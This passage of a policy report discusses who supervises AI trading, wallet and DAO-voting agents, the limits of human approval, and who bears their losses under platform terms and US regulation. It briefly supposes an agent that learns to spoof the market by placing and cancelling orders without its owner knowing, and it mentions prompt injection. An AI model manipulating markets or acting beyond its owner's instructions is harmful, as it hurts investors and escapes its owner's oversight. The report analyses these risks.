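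This would open the process to more people, but authors could try to game the filter, for example by submitting hundreds of versions of a proposal until one got through. A small deposit, returned if human reviewers judge the proposal serious, would make repeated submissions expensive while costing most honest authors little. People would still have to read some of the rejected proposals to check whether the filter was discarding good ones.

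## Supervision and responsibility for losses

When an agent makes a mistake, someone has to notice it, stop the agent and bear the loss. A brokerage customer usually has to do all three. When a DAO acts on a bad vote, it can be unclear who should do any of them.

### Who can stop an agent

| | Who can stop it | What stopping cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A brokerage customer's agent | The customer, by disconnecting it | Orders already filled |
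| A wallet agent run by a developer | The developer, by shutting down the program or its signing service | Payments the network has confirmed |
| A program acting on a DAO vote | A guardian or the keyholders of a multi-signature wallet, before the decision takes effect | Money already paid out or rules already changed |

According to Finder, which reviewed the terms of five platforms, Robinhood sends the customer a push notification for every trade, and its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. But the notification arrives after the agent has made the trade. The terms for Robinhood's employee test warned that people who let the agent trade unattended might not see the quotes and disclosures they would see when placing a trade themselves.

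A developer can shut down a wallet agent at any time, but a thief who has copied the private key can still move the funds. A smart contract with permission to spend the wallet's tokens can also keep spending them until somebody revokes that permission. If the agent manages other people's wallets, those people depend on the developer to react. In May 2026, Bankr's users had to wait for Bankr to halt transactions.

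In a DAO, switching off an AI delegate doesn't withdraw the votes it has cast. The token holder can choose another delegate, but if the vote snapshot has already been taken, the change only affects later votes. If the proposal passes, a guardian can still cancel it during the timelock. In a DAO without a guardian or keyholders, members may only be able to withdraw their deposits before the decision takes effect.

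### How well human approval works

If an agent has to ask before each trade or payment, its owner can stop a mistake before any money moves. Approval is good at catching mistakes that look odd. Most people, for example, would have questioned a request to send 52 million tokens to a stranger. Approval is much weaker against false news, because an owner who has read the same forged headline may well approve the sale.

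Approval also takes time. An agent that makes 20 requests an hour, each needing two minutes of checking, takes up 40 minutes of its owner's time every hour. An owner who spends five seconds on each request needs less than two minutes an hour, but can check little more than the name of the share and the amount.

The habit of relying on automation is probably a bigger problem than speed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed the error.

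The effect on a trading account depends on how many requests the owner receives:

wrong trades approved = requests × share that are wrong × share of wrong requests approved

Suppose an agent sends its owner 20 requests on each of 250 trading days a year, and one in 500 is wrong. Ten of the year's 5,000 requests would be wrong, and at the students' rate of 65%, the owner would approve six or seven of them. The rate could be lower for people risking their own money, but it could also be higher because the owner would see a wrong request only about once every five weeks, after approving hundreds of good ones.

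People also tend to require fewer approvals as they gain experience with an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise a programming agent, because the programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. It works less well for payments, which may be final before the owner can interrupt.

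Some platforms ask for approval earlier. Finder reports that Public, a US broker, has customers approve each agent before it goes live, and that SoFi's Composer lets customers test trading rules on past prices before switching the rules on. Customers then make one careful decision instead of thousands of quick ones. But testing on past prices can't show how an agent will respond to news that nobody anticipated.

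### Who bears the loss under the platforms' terms

Finder found that all five platforms, including Coinbase and Webull, place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood says that customers "assume all risk" for their agents' orders. Coinbase also offers a separate product, Coinbase Advisor, which is registered as an investment adviser and needs the customer's approval before it acts, but the customer still takes full responsibility for the trades.

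Wallet providers have similar terms. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* makes users responsible for everything their agents do or fail to do. MetaMask, a widely used crypto wallet, treats transactions and losses caused by an authorised agent as the user's own, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *MetaMask Terms of Use* (2026). Consumers in the UK and the EU keep any legal rights that a contract can't take away, according to the same summary.

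Robinhood's contract with a customer can determine which of them bears a trading loss, but it can't release Robinhood from duties that the law imposes on brokers. Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell point out in LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) that it is still unsettled whether an autonomous system that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice. If it is, regulators or courts would also have to decide whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the system.

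In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, if a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad trades or from bad investment advice. If an agent misreads an instruction and buys $1,700 of a share that then falls by 40%, the customer loses $680, but SIPC pays nothing because the shares are still in the account and the broker is still in business. Robinhood discloses that cryptocurrency held through its crypto service has no SIPC protection, and Cobo (2026) warns users of its agent wallet that no government deposit scheme insures their assets.

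In the EU, a saver's legal protection depends on who runs the trading program. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, a Swedish article, compares home-made agents with Avanza Sigma, a service in which an algorithm picks shares for wealthy customers. Avanza needs a licence, must assess whether the service suits the customer, and has to handle complaints. A saver who builds their own agent does not get these protections, and no Swedish authority is responsible for supervising the agent.

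### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood's launch, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about agentic trading and asked for written answers to 13 questions by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Foster and Sherman led the letter, which has seven signatures, though *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) also lists an eighth member, Brittany Pettersen.

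| Subject | What the members asked |
|---|---|
| Launch (questions 1 and 2) | Did the SEC consult brokers and AI firms, or give any of them formal approval, exemptions or guidance? |
| Safeguards (3 and 5) | Which does it require or recommend, such as position limits, trade approvals, logs and ways to dispute a trade? |
| Responsibility (4, 6, 7 and 8) | What do AI developers owe investors? Does a broker have fewer duties when the customer uses an outside agent? When must an agent or its developer register, and must it act in the user's best interest? |
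| Compliance and data (9 and 10) | Can particular models comply with securities law, and what may developers do with customers' information? |
| Errors and herding (11 and 12) | Has the SEC assessed correlated trading, market manipulation, invented or outdated information, prompt injection and rumours? |
| Powers (13) | Does the SEC have enough authority, or does Congress need to act? |

The members also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

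No public reply had appeared by late August, according to Finder. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) also found none two weeks after the deadline, but cautions against reading much into this. The SEC had no obligation to answer the letter, which was a request from members of the minority party, and agencies often reply to such requests privately.

Atkins had already stated a general principle in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026): firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". This principle covers a broker that builds its own agent. How it applies is much less clear when the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the model, and the customer connects the two, because any of them could be said to have deployed the agent. The members' sixth question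 is about this arrangement.

### What regulators did next

The SEC's later statements were mostly about the firms it regulates. In October, the head of its investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). Four days later, the SEC said it would examine financial firms' use of AI to check that they were protected against cyberattacks (Corso, 2026, *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*). Such examinations could uncover weak access controls, but they don't determine who pays for a bad trade.

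The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, named autonomous agents as a concern in its 2026 regulatory report, according to Finder. In July it asked for comments on how generative AI affects best execution, the duty to seek the most favourable terms for a customer's order, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Requests Industry Input On The Future Of Best Execution* (2026). In October its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He also wanted people at firms to answer for the results of their AI processes, IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports. A broker could still argue that an outside agent is the customer's process, not the broker's.

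The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives, has addressed trading by AI agents most directly. It scheduled a panel for 28 October on whether and how its rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for ideas. These are early steps towards a policy, and none creates a rule for a customer's own agent.

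Rules against market manipulation pose a separate problem because many depend on intent. Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. An agent might find that large buy orders raise the price, and start placing and cancelling them before it sells. Its owner asked only for profit and may not know what it is doing. LexBlog's lawyers say it is unclear who, if anyone, has the required intent in such a case. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing rules apply when they use AI, but did not address this point. The securities lawyer Joseph Hall (2026) raises the same difficulty in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* and argues that the July break-in made it less hypothetical.

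### When DAO members may be liable

A company's shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. Members of a DAO that has not registered as a company or another legal entity may not have that protection, and two US cases show how they could become liable.

The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal leveraged trading in cryptocurrency. The company that built the service had handed control to the DAO the year before. The company and its two founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC held the founders personally liable as members of the DAO who had voted with their tokens. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment against it. The judgment treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. The CFTC had sought this penalty from the DAO as an entity,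 so the court didn't decide whether ordinary voters would have to pay.

In the Lido DAO case, Andrew Samuels sued after losing money on the governance token of Lido, a service that pools customers' ether to earn rewards. He argued that the DAO had sold unregistered securities and that its large investors were partners in it. In November 2024, another federal judge in California allowed the claims against the DAO and three investment firms to proceed. The judge found that the DAO could be a general partnership, in which every partner is liable for the debts. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm because Samuels had alleged that it invested but not that it took a meaningful part in running the DAO. The preliminary ruling assessed whether the allegations were sufficient and did not decide whether they were true.

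In both cases, taking part in governance mattered more than owning tokens, but neither case involved an AI voter. If a member's agent votes on 200 proposals that the member has never read, a court could treat those votes as the member's own, since the member chose the agent and gave it instructions. Or it could find that someone who never looks at a proposal doesn't meaningfully take part in running the DAO. Responsibility is even less clear for a pool like Event Horizon's, whose users directed tokens that belonged to the DAO.

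Holding members liable for voting also gives them a reason not to vote. In the Ooki case, CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that the agency's approach would discourage good governance. A DAO can reduce its members' risk by adopting a legal form that limits their liability, such as the one Wyoming offers, but it then needs people to deal with courts and tax authorities on its behalf.

### Owners, platforms or developers

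Pan notes that no single US federal law divides liability between an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and its user. The argument for holding the owner responsible is that the owner chooses the goal, decides how much money to risk and keeps any profit. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, takes this view of customers who give outside agents access to their bank accounts, and speaks of a "liability transfer". The objection is that an owner can't inspect the model or test it against thousands of attacks. A hairdresser who sets a sensible goal and a low limit has done about as much as anyone could expect, but may still lose money because of a flaw that the developer knew about.

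Platforms are better placed to prevent losses. A broker can enforce limits that an agent can't change, and can see when hundreds of agents start selling the same share. But it doesn't choose the model or write the instructions. If brokers had to pay for every bad trade by an outside agent, most would probably block such agents, and customers might give an agent their password instead. It seems fairer to hold a platform responsible when a control it promised, such as a spending cap, fails than when a customer's strategy is poor.

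Only the developer can correct a weakness in the model itself, and one correction protects every user. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI companies should not be exempt from liability, because liability gives them a reason to build safe systems. However, the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has connected it to a brokerage account, and cannot control the customer's other software. Some losses are also just bad luck, so a developer that had to refund every losing trade would be insuring its customers against ordinary market risk.

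A Senate bill introduced in October by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy avoids that problem by covering only hacking, so it would not help an owner whose agent bought the wrong share. Operators could be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage through hacking, and developers could be liable if they knew an agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions.

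One loss can also have several causes. In the Lobstar Wilde transfer, the model's provider, the agent software, the owner and the model all contributed to the mistake. Dividing such a loss fairly requires a record of what each party did. With an outside agent, the broker has the orders, but the AI company may have the conversation that led to them. An owner who wants to be able to prove that an agent ignored an instruction should therefore keep copies of the instruction and the agent's replies.
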